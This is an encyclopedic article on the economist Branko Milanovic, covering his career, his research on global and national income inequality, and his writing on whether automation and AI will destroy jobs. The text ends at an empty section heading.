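# Branko Milanovic: His Career, His Work on Inequality and His Writing on Automation and AI

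## Education and career, from Belgrade to New York

Branko Milanovic (born in 1953) is a Serbian-American economist who measures income inequality within countries and among all the people of the world. He trained in economics and statistics, worked for about two decades in the research department of the World Bank, the Washington-based lender to developing countries, and has been at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY) since 2014. People read him on artificial intelligence because AI may change what he measures, which is who gets an economy's income and whether they get it from work or ownership. In 2016 he dismissed the fear of robots, but in 2026 he sketched an AI economy in which many people stay unemployable for years or permanently.

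Most of Milanovic's work starts from household surveys, in which statisticians pick a random national sample of families and ask what they earn or spend. The Gini coefficient condenses the answers into one number, from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1, or 100 on a percentage scale (one person has all the income). It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean income. So in a country with a Gini of 0.4, two random people's incomes differ on average by 80 percent of the mean.

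Labor income is what people get for working, mainly wages and salaries. Capital income is what they get for owning things: interest, dividends, rents and profits. In an interview with the Turkish news site Harici, Milanovic called the boundary between the two "a very strong line", since people have to work for one and not for the other. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. If a firm replaces a clerk with software and nothing else changes, the clerk's former wage becomes profit and the capital share rises.

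### Brussels, Belgrade and Florida

Milanovic told his CUNY colleague Paul Krugman, in a conversation for *Global Inequality* (2025), that he was born in France, though some biographies say Belgrade. He grew up in Belgrade, the son of a Yugoslav government official. In *Du Passé Faisons Table Rase*, Milanovic (2025) places his family in the "red bourgeoisie", the comfortable official class of a communist state, and recalls the domestic helper they employed from about 1960 to 1968. He thinks Yugoslav communism reproduced the class structure of capitalism, with less inequality. *Class Analyst* (Wellisz 2019), a profile in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes him hanging around the edge of the University of Belgrade in 1968, while students occupied it under banners reading "Down with the Red bourgeoisie!" He had his own bedroom, which was unusual, and he wondered whether the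 students meant families like his.

He went to high school in Brussels, where his father, an economist, was Yugoslavia's envoy to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Milanovic remembers the school as "very Marxist". His classmates were divided into leftists and "bourgeois" kids, and he, as a diplomat's son from a workers' state, did not quite belong with either. At university in Belgrade he first leaned toward philosophy. He chose economics, according to Wellisz, because it was more practical and let him combine statistics with his interest in social classes.

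Milanovic took a while to connect the two interests. He spent his last two years as an undergraduate on statistics, deriving the properties of one probability distribution after another with, as he told Krugman, "zero applications to anything". Then he saw a distribution of French incomes (or wealth, he no longer remembers which) in a French newspaper, and read about the Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve. The coefficient is calculated from the curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth of people, the poorest two tenths, and so on up to everybody. He now had a use for distributions that was also relevant to what he had been reading in Marx. By about 1975 he was drawing Lorenz curves by hand in big books of squared paper and fitting equations to them with a pocket calculator.

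Western economics helped Milanovic less than he had hoped. He got Alan Blinder's *Toward an Economic Theory of Income Distribution* through the American cultural center, but found page after page of equations based on assumptions he thought extraordinary. He still brings this up, and admits that it influenced his later criticism of how postwar economists treated inequality.

He graduated in 1977, according to IFDT, a Belgrade research institute. He then went to Florida State University in Tallahassee on a fellowship for graduate study. The cheap food, big cars, inequality and racial discrimination there all struck him. He returned to Belgrade after two years. The encyclopedia entry *Milanovic, Branko 1953-* lists a master's degree from Florida State and two periods as a research fellow at Belgrade's Institute of Economic Sciences, in 1980–83 and 1986–88. His first journal article, in 1982,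 was about the labor-managed firm, the kind of worker-run enterprise on which Yugoslavia based its version of socialism.

### A thesis on inequality in a classless state

Milanovic received his doctorate from the University of Belgrade in 1987 for a dissertation on income inequality in Yugoslavia. He needed household survey data, which were rare, and got them from a friend at the federal statistical office. The University of Groningen's *Leading professor of inequality Branko Milanovic appointed Maddison Chair* (2019) credits him with pioneering the use of survey microdata, the records of individual households. Published averages can show that one republic is richer than another, but researchers need household records to measure the gap between rich and poor within each republic.

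Communist governments held that they had abolished private ownership of capital and, with it, social classes, so officially there was little inequality to study. Ranking Yugoslav households from poorest to richest invited the question of who was at the top, which the students of 1968 had already answered. The thesis "raised eyebrows", Wellisz writes, as did Milanovic's decision not to join the Communist Party. He was still able to finish it, and a revised version came out as a book in Belgrade in 1990.

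He has since argued that American economists of the period had a similar blind spot, for a related reason. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union over which society had done away with class. The American case was that anyone could get rich, so it hardly mattered who owned capital at a given moment. Economic theory moved the same way, he told Harici, by treating capital and labor as two of the many assets a person might hold. His interpretation puts more weight on politics than many economists would, but it fits his experience of the field, which he says had no particular appeal for economists from around 1980 until the financial crisis of 2008.

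### The World Bank: Poland, then the transition

Milanovic was the World Bank's country economist for Poland from 1988 to 1991, according to *Milanovic, Branko 1953-*. The same entry lists a 1986 World Bank paper of his on Turkish exports, so he had probably done some work for the Bank before 1988. He then moved to the research department. Milanovic (2022), in *Curriculum Vitae*, says he was lead economist there from 1991 to 2013, while IFDT dates his time in the department from 1990. Lead economist was a senior research post, not the head of the department, although the University of Groningen says he led it. Alan Gelb, who hired him into a small team working on the transition from communism to markets, headed his unit, and someone else succeeded Gelb.

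He had contacts across Eastern Europe from his Yugoslav thesis, and in Poland he found a problem that suited his methods. The Polish state was spending about 15 percent of GDP on subsidies, mostly for food and fuel, and he wanted to know who was getting the money. Subsidies like these go to whoever buys the cheap bread or coal, in proportion to how much they buy, and don't appear in anyone's pay. He therefore had to work out who received them from households' circumstances, then compare the result with the distribution of income. The answer matters to a government about to abolish the subsidies.

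Through the 1990s he extended this work to poverty, cash benefits, taxes and privatization in the former communist countries. In a 1998 book he compared the economic slump there with the Great Depression. Real income per head in Russia and the other Slavic republics of the former Soviet Union fell by 54 percent between 1988 and 1993, according to a review of the book quoted in *Milanovic, Branko 1953-*.

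According to The Globalist's *Branko Milanovic*, he likes to point out that Yugoslavia disappeared four years after he defended his thesis on it. His second subject, the transition, soon ended too, when most of the countries he was studying joined the European Union.

### Pooling the world's surveys

In 1995, Milanovic proposed the idea that made his name, which was to treat the world as a single country and rank everybody in it by income. The Bank was collecting household surveys from around the world, but its economists studied the countries one by one. "We never put them together," he recalls telling his new boss, Gelb's successor, in the account he gave Wellisz.

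Nobody runs a survey of the whole world, so Milanovic had to build the equivalent from national ones. He needed surveys covering some 90 to 95 percent of the world's people, which he then merged, weighting each country by population. He also had to convert every income into purchasing-power-parity dollars, which correct for differences in price levels. His example for Krugman was Spain, where a dollar changed into euros buys about 30 percent more than it does in New York, so a Spanish income is worth more than its value at the exchange rate. Currency changes and poor price data for Eastern Europe slowed the work. It took him until 1999 to produce the first study of global income distribution based on household surveys, which covered 1988 and 1993. The *Economic Journal* published it in 2002.

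Milanovic could not have measured global inequality from household surveys a decade earlier, because there were no usable surveys for the Soviet republics, China or most of Africa until the mid to late 1980s, as he explained to McElwee in *On Income Inequality*, an interview for the think tank Demos. It also helped that his unit at the World Bank was already using the surveys to count the poor, since going from there to measuring inequality is technically a small step. He is fairly modest about having been first. He notes that a couple of papers in the 1970s used a similar approach, though with fewer countries and no household records, and that François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson were working at the same time on a history of world income distribution going back to 1820, which had to rely on many more assumptions.

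He says economists were "absolutely uninterested" at first. Political philosophers sought him out instead. They were arguing about what rich countries owe to poor ones and did not know how large the gap between the world's people was.

The method still has two weaknesses: it lacks recent data for some countries, and it misses billionaires. When he assembled data for 2023, he found recent surveys for only about 12 African countries, which have about 45 percent of the continent's population, and he did not want to present results that left out so many of the world's poorest people. The richest people in his surveys are affluent professionals, "people like us", as he put it to Krugman, and billionaires such as Elon Musk are not in the sample. Their absence has little effect on most questions about the world's middle, but it matters more for questions about who owns capital, because they hold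 the largest fortunes.

### Leave, teaching and some conflicting dates

Milanovic wrote up the global work in *Worlds Apart*, published in 2005. The Stone Center, the CUNY research center where he now works, says he was lead economist at the Bank for "almost 20 years" and left to write that book. Taken literally, this would mean he left by 2005, eight years before the date he gives. Most likely he took a leave of absence. He was a senior associate at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in those years, and Carnegie's profile, *Branko Milanovic*, describes a two-year assignment and still lists him as a lead economist at the Bank. Subtracting two or three years at Carnegie from his 22 at the Bank also gives about the Stone Center's figure.

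Milanovic's CV gives 2006 as the end of his Carnegie stay, while the Stone Center's page gives 2005. 2005 is more likely, since the assignment was for two years and began in 2003. He remained affiliated with Carnegie as an adjunct scholar until early 2010.

Alongside his research, he taught courses on the economics of transition at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington until 2007. He started there in 1996 according to his CV and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, or in 1997 according to the Stone Center. He was a professor at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy from 2007 to 2013, and held visiting posts at All Souls College, Oxford, and Universidad Carlos III in Madrid in 2010–11.

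### New York, London and Groningen

He left the Bank in 2013 and moved to the CUNY Graduate Center the next year. Milanovic lists himself as visiting presidential professor there from 2014 to 2019, distinguished lecturer from 2019 to 2022, and research professor since then. He also lists himself as a senior scholar at the Stone Center on Socio-Economic Inequality for the whole period, but the center did not yet have that name in 2014. It was then an outpost of LIS, the Luxembourg Income Study, a data center that makes household surveys from different countries comparable. LIS called it "our satellite office" when announcing that Krugman would join in July 2014. The present name dates from 2016, when a $2.5 million gift from the foundation of James and Cathleen Stone paid for what the Stone Center (2018) describes as a renaming and expansion.

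The center does quantitative research on inequality, trains doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and still houses the US office of LIS. The Stone Center's *Our Mission* explains that its donors wanted more work on wealth at the very top. Milanovic's surveys miss that part of the distribution. A separate team at the center runs the GC Wealth Project, a public collection of data on wealth. In February 2026 the Stones gave another $10 million, bringing their total to $24.36 million, and the CUNY Graduate Center (2026) named Milanovic and Krugman among the center's senior scholars.

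Milanovic received two European appointments in 2019. The London School of Economics made him Centennial Professor at its International Inequalities Institute for one term a year from 2020 to 2023 (LSE, 2019), and he kept his CUNY post throughout. He is now a visiting professor at LSE. The University of Groningen in the Netherlands made him the third holder of its honorary Maddison Chair. The chair commemorates Angus Maddison, who reconstructed the economic growth of countries over centuries, and it suits Milanovic's historical work on incomes before industrialization.

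Since leaving the Bank, he has also become a prolific essayist. Milanovic counts 157 op-eds in 2020, not including posts on his own blog, and he publishes several short pieces a month on his Substack newsletter, *Global Inequality and More 3.0*. He writes these "on the spur of the moment" and in one sitting, usually after an idea comes to him while he is walking or reading.

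## Research, books and honors

### The first global Gini from household surveys

In *True World Income Distribution, 1988 and 1993* (2002), Milanovic used pooled surveys to estimate the global Gini at 63 in 1988 and 66 in 1993, on a scale of 0 to 100. The United States had a Gini of about 37 at the time.

He explained the method in a November 2000 working paper. He split each country's people into about eleven groups, usually tenths, and gave everyone in a group the group's average income. This slightly understates inequality, because it ignores differences inside each group. The largest group was 180 million people in rural China, whose income averaged $615 a year.

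Converting incomes into purchasing-power dollars greatly affects the result. An Indian with 7,000 rupees a year in 1993 counts as having $1,000, not the $230 the rupees would have been worth at the exchange rate. At market exchange rates, the global Gini for 1993 would have been about 80.

In 1993 the richest 1 percent of people received 9.5 percent of the world's income, more than the 8.5 percent that went to the poorest half. Most of the inequality was between countries. If everyone had received their own country's average income, the global Gini index would still have been 58.

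The increase from 63 to 66 is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points and the change could be noise. Statisticians later found from better price data that prices in China, India and other Asian countries were higher than they had thought, so people there were poorer than they had thought. Using the new prices and an improved set of surveys, Milanovic and a co-author put the Gini at 72.2 in 1988 and 71.9 in 1993. Inequality was therefore higher than he had first estimated, and it may not have risen in those five years.

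### *Worlds Apart* and the citizenship premium

People who disagreed about whether globalization was making the world more equal were often measuring different kinds of inequality. In his 2005 book *Worlds Apart*, Milanovic distinguished three. Concept 1 compares countries' average incomes, with Luxembourg counting as much as China. Concept 2 weights these averages by population. Concept 3 compares the incomes of individuals, as his global Gini does.

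The choice of concept can change whether inequality appears to have risen or fallen. In a talk at Carnegie, summarized in *Worlds Apart: Book Discussion* (Vyborny, 2005), Milanovic said that Concept 1 inequality had risen since the 1950s because Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe had fallen behind. He said that Concept 2 inequality had fallen, almost entirely because of China and India, but that the fall disappeared when he used alternative data. Concept 3 inequality was very high, he said, but he could not tell whether it was rising or falling. At the same event, the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that only Concept 3 matters morally.

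The gaps between countries led Milanovic to what he calls the citizenship premium, the extra income people have because they live in a richer country. About 97 percent of people live where they were born, so for most of them the premium is a matter of luck. For *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), he used surveys from around 2008 for 118 countries and divided the people of each country into 100 income groups. In a regression, the country where each group lived accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income, or 66 percent when he gave populous countries more weight.

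Published figures for the size of the premium conflict. Milanovic measures it against the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in his data, and reports a premium of 355 percent for the United States, 329 percent for Sweden, 164 percent for Brazil and 32 percent for Yemen. He gives the same numbers in *Income inequality and citizenship*, a column for general readers. But Wellisz writes that an American will earn 93 times more than someone born in the poorest country.

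The larger figure fits the data much better. The regression implies a typical Congolese income of about $185 a year. Adding 355 percent gives about $840, well below the $2,500 that the same article reports for the poorest 1 percent of Americans. Multiplying $185 by 93 gives about $17,000, which is plausible for a typical American in 2008. The low percentages probably come from a mistake with logarithms. In this kind of regression, a coefficient of 4.55 means that incomes are *e* to the power of 4.55, or about 95, times as high. Treating 4.55 as the ratio and subtracting 1 gives 355 percent. If that is the mistake, typical incomes were about 73 times Congo's in Sweden, 14 times in Brazil and nearly 4 times in Yemen.

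The regression compares the residents of two countries, who also differ in schooling, language and much else, so a Congolese worker who moved to the United States should not expect 93 times her old income. In his column, Milanovic writes of migrants doubling or tripling their real incomes.

He also found that the premium varies with a person's place in the national income distribution. Sweden's advantage over Congo is larger for the poor than for the rich, while Brazil's is larger for the rich. Migrants who expect to end up near the bottom should therefore prefer an equal country to an unequal one with the same average income. Milanovic finds this unpleasant because it means a generous welfare state will tend to attract less-skilled migrants. As Wellisz describes it, he proposes that rich countries admit more immigrants but give them fewer rights than citizens, and perhaps tax them to compensate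 workers they displace. Many people who like his analysis will dislike this proposal because it creates a legal underclass.

### The elephant curve

Milanovic's best-known result came from tracking the global income distribution over time. He and Christoph Lakner, a World Bank economist, circulated it in 2013 and published it in a journal as *Global Income Distribution* (2016). They used 565 household surveys to compare 1988, just before the fall of the Berlin Wall, with 2008, the year of the financial crisis.

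The horizontal axis of their graph ranks the world's people from poorest to richest, and the vertical axis shows the percentage growth in real income at each rank over the twenty years. Growth is high around the middle, drops almost to zero around the 80th to 85th percentile, then rises sharply at the very top, so the line looks like an elephant with a raised trunk.

| Place in the world distribution | Income per person, 1988 | Income per person, 2008 | Growth |
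|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | $201 | $251 | 25% |
| 40th to 50th percentile | $552 | $941 | 71% |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | 72% |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | 5% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | $12,960 | $15,113 | 17% |
| Top 1% | $38,964 | $64,213 | 65% |
| World average | $3,295 | $4,097 | 24% |

*Annual incomes in 2005 purchasing-power dollars, from Lakner and Milanovic.*

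The most successful part of the 1988 distribution was just below the median. Ninety percent of the people there lived in Asia, and most were around the middle of the Chinese or Indian distribution. The 81st to 90th percentiles included 420 million people, about 365 million of whom lived in rich countries or in Eastern European countries that later joined the European Union. They generally came from the poorer half of their own country.

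Percentage growth makes the gains in the middle of the global income distribution look large because incomes there started so low. Income at the global median rose by about $400, while income in the top 1 percent rose by about $25,000. The top 5 percent received 44 percent of the world's additional income.

Many commentators used the graph to explain Brexit and Donald Trump, arguing that globalization had enriched Asia and the plutocrats while Western workers got nothing. Adam Corlett of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, checked this against the data in *Examining an elephant* (2016). One of his objections was that the 2008 data included poorer countries that were missing in 1988, which pulled down measured growth. With the same countries in both years, average growth was 32 percent instead of 24. Poor countries' populations had also grown faster, which pulled the average down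 further. When Corlett held each country's share of the population at its 1988 level, growth rose to 41 percent, and incomes around the 80th percentile no longer stagnated.

Corlett also found that Japan and Eastern Europe accounted for much of the weak income growth in the rich world. The Japanese data were probably flawed, and Eastern European incomes had collapsed with communism. In the remaining rich countries, real incomes grew by 52 percent on average. The United States came closest to the popular story, with low but positive growth for its poorer groups.

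Lakner and Milanovic replied on a World Bank blog that commentators were wrong to conclude from Corlett's work that their results were not robust. Their paper already contained a partial answer, a second version of the curve that followed the same tenths of the income distribution in the same 63 countries from 1988 to 2008. Average growth was 41 percent, the same as Corlett's final figure, and the curve still had its elephant shape. Incomes in almost the entire lower half of the distribution in the United States, Germany, Austria, Denmark and Greece grew by less than 20 percent in twenty years, or at best 0.9 percent a year.

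The Western lower middle class gained something, as Corlett argued, but far less than most of the world, as Lakner and Milanovic's curve showed. Neither calculation can establish that trade was the reason, and the differences Corlett found among rich countries suggest that national policy mattered a lot.

Other researchers have revised the elephant curve. Thomas Piketty's team added data that capture the very rich better than surveys do. They found that the top 1 percent received twice as much of the world's growth between 1980 and 2016 as the bottom half, and Piketty told Wellisz that the elephant looked "more like a mammoth". One economist at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, thought it looked more like a brontosaurus. Brookings' *New insights into the distribution of world income* confirmed parts of the original findings with new data but made more cautious claims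 about the curve's shape.

The shape did not last. In a 2020 update, *Elephant Who Lost Its Trunk*, Milanovic reported that after 2008 Asia had kept growing, income growth among the top 1 percent had slowed, and the poorest people's incomes had risen fastest. He calls the period since 1988 "the greatest reshuffle of individual incomes since the Industrial Revolution" because many Chinese households have overtaken people in richer countries who used to be far ahead of them.

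### Kuznets waves

The elephant curve covers only two decades, and Milanovic wanted to know why inequality within countries rises and falls over centuries. The standard answer came from the American economist Simon Kuznets. He argued in 1955 that inequality rises as people leave farms for cities, where incomes are higher and more varied, and falls once most of them have moved. His theory predicts a single rise and fall, which fitted rich countries well until about 1980, when inequality started rising again.

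In *Global Inequality* (2016), Milanovic argues that inequality moves in repeated waves, rather than rising and falling once as Simon Kuznets had proposed. In the first wave, inequality rose through the 19th century and fell for much of the 20th. He attributes the fall to both "malign" forces, such as wars and hyperinflation, which destroyed wealth, and "benign" ones, such as progressive taxes, unions and mass education. A second wave began around 1980.

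Technology helps start each wave. The Industrial Revolution moved workers from farms to factories, and information technology then moved them from factories to services, where pay varies more and unions find it harder to organize. Early owners of new technology also make large profits. Milanovic thinks globalization contributed too, because it let firms hire cheaper workers abroad and made capital harder to tax. He expects some of technology's effect to fade as competitors reduce the early profits, and he allows that later inventions could favor less-skilled workers.

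Before industrialization, wars and epidemics drove changes in inequality, and poverty limited how high it could rise. Milanovic worked out this limit with the economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson in a 2011 article. If average income is *α* times what people need to survive, and a tiny elite takes everything above subsistence, the elite's share of income and the Gini coefficient both equal (*α* − 1)/*α*. When average income is twice subsistence, the Gini cannot go above 0.5 without people starving, while at four times subsistence it can reach 0.75. Economic growth therefore raises the maximum possible inequality, though actual inequality need not rise.

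Piketty has a more pessimistic theory. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* he argued that capitalism tends to make inequality grow, because the return on capital usually exceeds the growth rate of the economy, and that the more equal decades after the world wars were an exception. Milanovic thinks they were the downward part of a wave, and Dorling agrees with him in *Dynamics of inequality*. Therborn notes in his own *Dynamics of Inequality* that Piketty concentrates on top income shares in selected countries. Milanovic studies the whole world.

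The theory is based on too few cases. Rich countries have had one complete wave since industrialization and part of another. Milanovic's list of forces is long enough to explain almost any rise or fall in inequality after the fact, and it doesn't predict when the present wave will turn. He was gloomy about rich countries, where he expected globalization and technology to keep squeezing the middle class. He favored spreading capital and education more widely over relying on taxes and benefits, since the rich can move their money abroad.

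The German translation of the book won the Bruno Kreisky Prize for the best political book of 2016 and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's Hans Matthöfer Prize in 2018. Milanovic and the economist Mariana Mazzucato shared the 2018 Leontief Prize, which is given for work that advances economic thought.

### When a higher capital share raises inequality

In a chapter of *After Piketty* (2017), a collection of economists' responses to Piketty's book, Milanovic examined whether inequality between people has to rise when owners of capital get a larger share of national income. He thought this step in Piketty's argument needed more attention, and concluded that whether inequality rises depends on who owns the capital.

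The reasoning follows from a standard way of splitting up the Gini:

*G* = *s* × *C*ₖ + (1 − *s*) × *C*ₗ

Here *s* is the capital share of people's incomes, and *C*ₖ and *C*ₗ measure how concentrated capital income and labor income are among people with high total incomes. Both work like Ginis, except that they rank people by total income. If *s* rises and nothing else changes, the Gini rises when *C*ₖ is larger than *C*ₗ and falls when it is smaller.

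If *C*ₖ is 0.7 and *C*ₗ is 0.4, a capital share of 30 percent gives a Gini of 0.49, and raising the share to 40 percent lifts it to 0.52. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, *C*ₖ would be zero, and the same increase in the capital share would lower the Gini from 0.28 to 0.24. In existing capitalist countries, a higher capital share normally means more inequality because capital income is much more concentrated than wages, but governments could change how capital ownership is distributed.

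### *Capitalism, Alone* and homoploutia

In *Capitalism, Alone* (2019), Milanovic argued that capitalism no longer has a rival as a way of organizing production, and that the competition is now between two versions of it. The United States leads what he calls liberal meritocratic capitalism, in which careers are formally open to everyone but the rich can pass on their advantages. China leads political capitalism, in which an efficient bureaucracy delivers growth and the state applies the law selectively, which makes corruption part of the system.

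Milanovic counts China as capitalist, using a definition he takes from Marx and Max Weber. Under that definition, private owners carry out most production, they hire legally free workers, and nobody plans the whole economy. China meets these conditions. State firms made nearly all of its industrial output in the late 1970s and now make about a fifth. Critics object that the Communist Party controls the banks and can force any entrepreneur to obey it. They are concerned with who has the final say over private firms, which the definition doesn't address.

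The American half of the book describes how the rich have changed. A 19th-century capitalist lived on rents and profits and did not need a salary. Many of today's rich are highly paid managers, doctors, lawyers or financiers who also own a lot of stocks and property. Milanovic calls this homoploutia, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". He described the pattern in *Capitalism, Alone* and used the word in the title of a 2020 paper with the economist Yonatan Berman.

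Homoploutia is the share of people in the top tenth by labor income who are also in the top tenth by capital income. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, the share would be 10 percent, and 1 percent of the population would be in both groups. In a society of pure workers and pure capitalists, it would be zero. In the United States it is now about 30 percent, so about 3 percent of the population is in both groups.

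In the United States, the overlap between the biggest owners and the best-paid workers was about 17 percent in 1985 and has risen sharply since. Berman and Milanovic attribute about a fifth of the growth in US income inequality since the mid-1980s to this rise. Mexico is closer to the older pattern, in which the two groups are mostly different people.

The overlap can arise because people with high salaries save and buy assets, or because children of wealthy families go to expensive universities and get well-paid jobs. The first route seems fairer, but the measure can't separate the two. Either way, the homoploutic rich are harder to oppose than idle heirs because they can say they work for their money. A tenth of the US population is over 30 million people, so homoploutia mostly concerns affluent professionals rather than billionaires, whom the surveys miss anyway.

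### Later books

*Visions of Inequality* (2023) is a history of how economists have thought about inequality, from François Quesnay in 18th-century France through Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Karl Marx and Vilfredo Pareto to Kuznets. Milanovic argues that each of them saw the inequality of his own time and place. Ricardo saw a conflict between landlords, capitalists and workers, while Pareto saw elites replacing each other. Serious study of inequality then declined in both blocs during the Cold War, for the political reasons Milanovic had experienced in Belgrade.

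The eclipse is the most debatable part. Anthony Atkinson published his influential index of inequality in 1970, in the middle of it, and Lakner and Milanovic use the index themselves. Milanovic defends the claim by arguing that a major study of inequality needs a theory and a story about which groups are in conflict, as well as good measurement. By that standard he can dismiss a good deal of careful work. The History of Economics Society gave the book its Joseph J. Spengler Prize in 2025.

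*The World Under Capitalism* (2025) collects his shorter pieces on economics, politics, history and culture. Many are about what happens when people apply market reasoning to the rest of life, though the book has no single thesis.

His latest book, *The Great Global Transformation*, came out in Britain in November 2025 and in the United States in 2026. It connects the end of globalization to the reshuffling of world incomes, much of which globalization had caused. In his account, China's rise led the United States to see it as a rival rather than a market, and Western voters who had lost ground turned against an elite that had not. Milanovic calls what is replacing the old order "national market liberalism", under which governments keep low taxes and free markets at home but give up free trade and open borders. Corlett's results complicate the argument about voters. Incomes grew quite fast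 in several rich countries where nationalists have since gained support, so falling behind Asia can't be the whole explanation.

The University of Geneva awarded Milanovic an honorary doctorate in October 2025.

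## The case against fearing automation

Milanovic's books treat technology mainly as one cause of inequality among several. Most of what he has written about robots and AI themselves is in short pieces online. He began blogging in 2014 and started his Substack newsletter in 2019, according to the Stone Center. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), he says he is "somewhat embarrassed" to add to the deluge of articles on AI, then lists his own contributions to it. The list leaves out his older posts on robots. With those and a few others added, the chronology is:

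- October 2015: a blog post on two possible futures for work, reprinted as Social Europe's *How Technology Can Eradicate Unemployment And Jobs At The Same Time* (2015)
- 12 September 2016: a blog post on robots and three fallacies
- 2019: a reworked version of the robots post in the last chapter of *Capitalism, Alone* (2019)
- 25 September 2025: a note in *Global Inequality and More 3.0* on new technologies in China, where digital communication is changing everyday life
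- 29 September 2025: a post on technology and inequality, reprinted as *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies*
- Spring 2026: *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, followed by a Serbian translation in June, *Veštačka inteligencija i kraj kapitalizma* (2026), and a reprint in July, Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*
- Later in 2026: a sketch of the classes in an AI economy
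- 14 September 2026: the essay with his own list
- 17 September 2026: *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), written with the historian Nils Gilman for the magazine Noema

### Two futures for work

In October 2015 Milanovic went to a talk about the "Uber economy" and noticed that people were telling two contradictory stories about work. In one, robots take most of the jobs and people have too much free time. In the other, people have no free time because they use it to drive strangers around and rent out their homes.

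He thought robots could well take most routine jobs. Whether this raises capital's share of income depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, the return on capital falls too little to offset the growth in capital per worker, so owners get a larger share of income. Suppose capital gets 30 percent of income and the elasticity is 2. Doubling capital per worker then raises capital's share to about 38 percent, whereas with an elasticity of 1 it would stay at 30 percent.

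Milanovic pictured the result as a society of "Mark Zuckerbergs, personal trainers and the unemployed guys living in Miami". The unemployed would live on a guaranteed income, and service workers would earn somewhat more.

In the other story, firms break each job into tiny tasks and hire a different person for each one. Amateurs replace trained workers, and everyone works for several employers a day. "No one would be unemployed and no one would hold a job", he wrote. He suspected both things would happen together, and expected people to have too little free time rather than too much.

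Milanovic also argued that new occupations would appear. One of his examples was surrogate motherhood, which became a paid job only after changes in law and medicine. When people asked him, as they sometimes did, whether male auto-workers from Detroit could become surrogate mothers, he replied that they could not, but that after a while there would be no more auto-workers. This is a reasonable answer about the economy as a whole, but it offers little help to auto-workers who lose their jobs.

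### Robots as ordinary machines

Milanovic was more dismissive in his September 2016 post on robots, nearly all of which he kept in *Capitalism, Alone*. Companies have been replacing workers with machines since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks robots seem different mainly because people are fascinated by machines that resemble humans. Robots might raise capital's share of income, but so might any other labor-saving machine.

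Milanovic argues mainly against the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done, known as the lump of labor fallacy. If the amount were fixed, every job automated would leave one fewer for people. He accepts that this is roughly true in the short run. Over longer periods the number of jobs changes, and he argues that for two centuries new technologies have created more and better jobs than they destroyed. A century ago nobody could have listed the jobs that cars would create, in Detroit's factories or at the Michelin restaurant guide. So not being able to list the jobs robots will create is poor evidence that they won't create any.

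The other fallacy about work is that human needs are limited. Milanovic thinks needs depend on the technology people have. A Roman senator may have wished he could record his speech, but the wish had no economic importance because no one could sell him a recorder. Smartphones created a demand for apps that connect dog owners with dog-walkers. Milanovic also describes a third fallacy, about raw materials. When a material becomes scarce, he argues, its price rises and people find substitutes, as they did with synthetic rubber.

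Milanovic's case rests on economic reasoning as well as past experience. He argues that machines make existing goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on the new things that technology makes possible, and somebody has to produce those things. He admits that some workers will lose their jobs or have their wages cut, and calls these losses tragic for the people involved, but says they do not affect society as a whole.

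The argument is weakest where it moves from new wants to new jobs. Unlimited needs mean unlimited demand for goods and services, but this creates work for people only where they do it better or more cheaply than machines. In *Capitalism, Alone*, Milanovic shows how badly people forecast technology by quoting the economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who claimed about two hundred years ago that no machine would ever match even the worst horses at carrying people and goods through a crowded city. The example also illustrates the weakness in the argument, because demand for transport has grown enormously since then and almost none of the growth has gone to horses.

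Milanovic met this argument again in September 2026, when he described a paper by Matthew Lowenstein that compares humans with horses, whose numbers plummeted once machines could do their work. Humans have so far kept an advantage over machines in many tasks, so two centuries of experience don't settle what happens if they lose it. In his 2025 post on inequality, Milanovic had likened AI to the self-acting mule, a machine that took over cotton spinning in the 1820s, but he added that machines have been replacing increasingly skilled labor. Displaced workers could often move to jobs that machines could not yet do, but there are fewer of those jobs as machines improve.

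### The lump of labor dispute

The blogger Sandwichman replied to the robots post on the day it appeared, in EconoSpeak's *Branko's Lumps* (2016). Sandwichman complained that economists keep accusing other people of believing in a fixed amount of work without showing that anyone believes it. A search of older literature had instead turned up the idea that one person's gain is another's loss. Montaigne and Francis Bacon both held it, but it is a maxim about profit and doesn't imply a fixed number of jobs.

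Sandwichman also quoted James Bonar, a British economist who lectured in 1910 on phrases that economists use in place of arguments, including "in the long run". David Ricardo at first thought that machinery would benefit workers, but later wrote that it could make the population "redundant". More orthodox economists answered that machines eventually employ more people than they displace. Bonar remarked that this was supposed to console the hand-loom weaver. He accepted that machines make production cheaper, but denied that any economic tendency shares out the gains fairly, because their distribution depends on law and politics.

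Sandwichman is right about the label. Milanovic names nobody who thinks the number of jobs is fixed, and people can fear robots without believing that. They may expect new jobs to come too slowly or pay too little, or expect machines to take the new jobs as well. Milanovic is also unfair to John Maynard Keynes, whom he accuses of believing that human needs are limited. In the essay Milanovic cites, Keynes distinguished the desire to feel superior to other people from other needs and said it might well be insatiable.

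Milanovic's historical claim still holds, since it doesn't depend on what anybody believed. Two centuries of mechanization have not led to permanent mass unemployment, and Sandwichman gives no counterexample. Bonar's point about sharing also holds, but it is a stronger objection to another of Milanovic's claims, that there are no "owners of robots", only companies that invest in them. One EconoSpeak reader gave up on the post at that sentence. Companies have owners, and Milanovic's own work on the capital share shows how much it matters who they are. By September 2026, Milanovic was writing that "AI companies are owned by actual people", most of them well-off.

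A reader of the cross-post, Angry Bear's *Branko's Lumps* (2016), was struck that Milanovic conceded the short-run limit on jobs, which few critics of the fallacy do. The concession does not specify how long the short run lasts.

### Jobs at risk and basic income

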